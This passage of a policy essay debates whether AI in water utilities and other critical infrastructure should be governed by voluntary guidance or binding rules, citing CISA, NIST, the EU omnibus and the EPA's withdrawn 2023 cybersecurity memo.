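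In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue for acting soon because fixing AI systems after they have become part of essential services could be prohibitively expensive. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they are still struggling with. They address their recommendations to companies as well as to federal and state governments, so their argument supports early safeguards more clearly than legislation in particular.

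The argument for voluntary guidance is that nobody yet knows how to write a good technical rule. CISA and its partners admit that standards for AI in operational technology are lacking, and NIST is still collecting examples for its profile. Europe's experience partly supports this view, since the European Union acknowledged in the omnibus that late standards and late national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. When a law demands "appropriate" accuracy without an agreed test, companies have to guess what it requires, and small water companies are the least able to afford legal advice. Agencies can also change guidance in months, while the omnibus needed a new act of the European Parliament and Council.

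A similar dispute over cybersecurity rules for US water systems was partly about who should write them. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, two water industry associations joined them, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. The opponents argued that the agency had exceeded its powers and that the costs would fall on small systems. But one of the associations, the American Water Works Association, has supported binding cybersecurity standards from an industry-led body with federal oversight, much like NERC's role for the grid.

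Companies may also be judged against voluntary guidance. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects that regulators and people suing a company could use a separate NIST draft, the Cyber AI Profile, as a benchmark for whether the company took enough care. A plant that ignored the nine agencies' voluntary advice might face similar questions after an accident.

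Without AI standards, regulators can't yet specify how to certify a neural network that runs a pump. They could still require an independent high-level switch, a fallback that staff test on a schedule and a log of every AI action. The lack of standards is a weaker argument against these rules, because inspectors could check all three without examining the network. For a detector that only advises an operator, even these rules might cost a small utility more than they are worth, and guidance may be enough as long as the plant keeps its conventional alarms.
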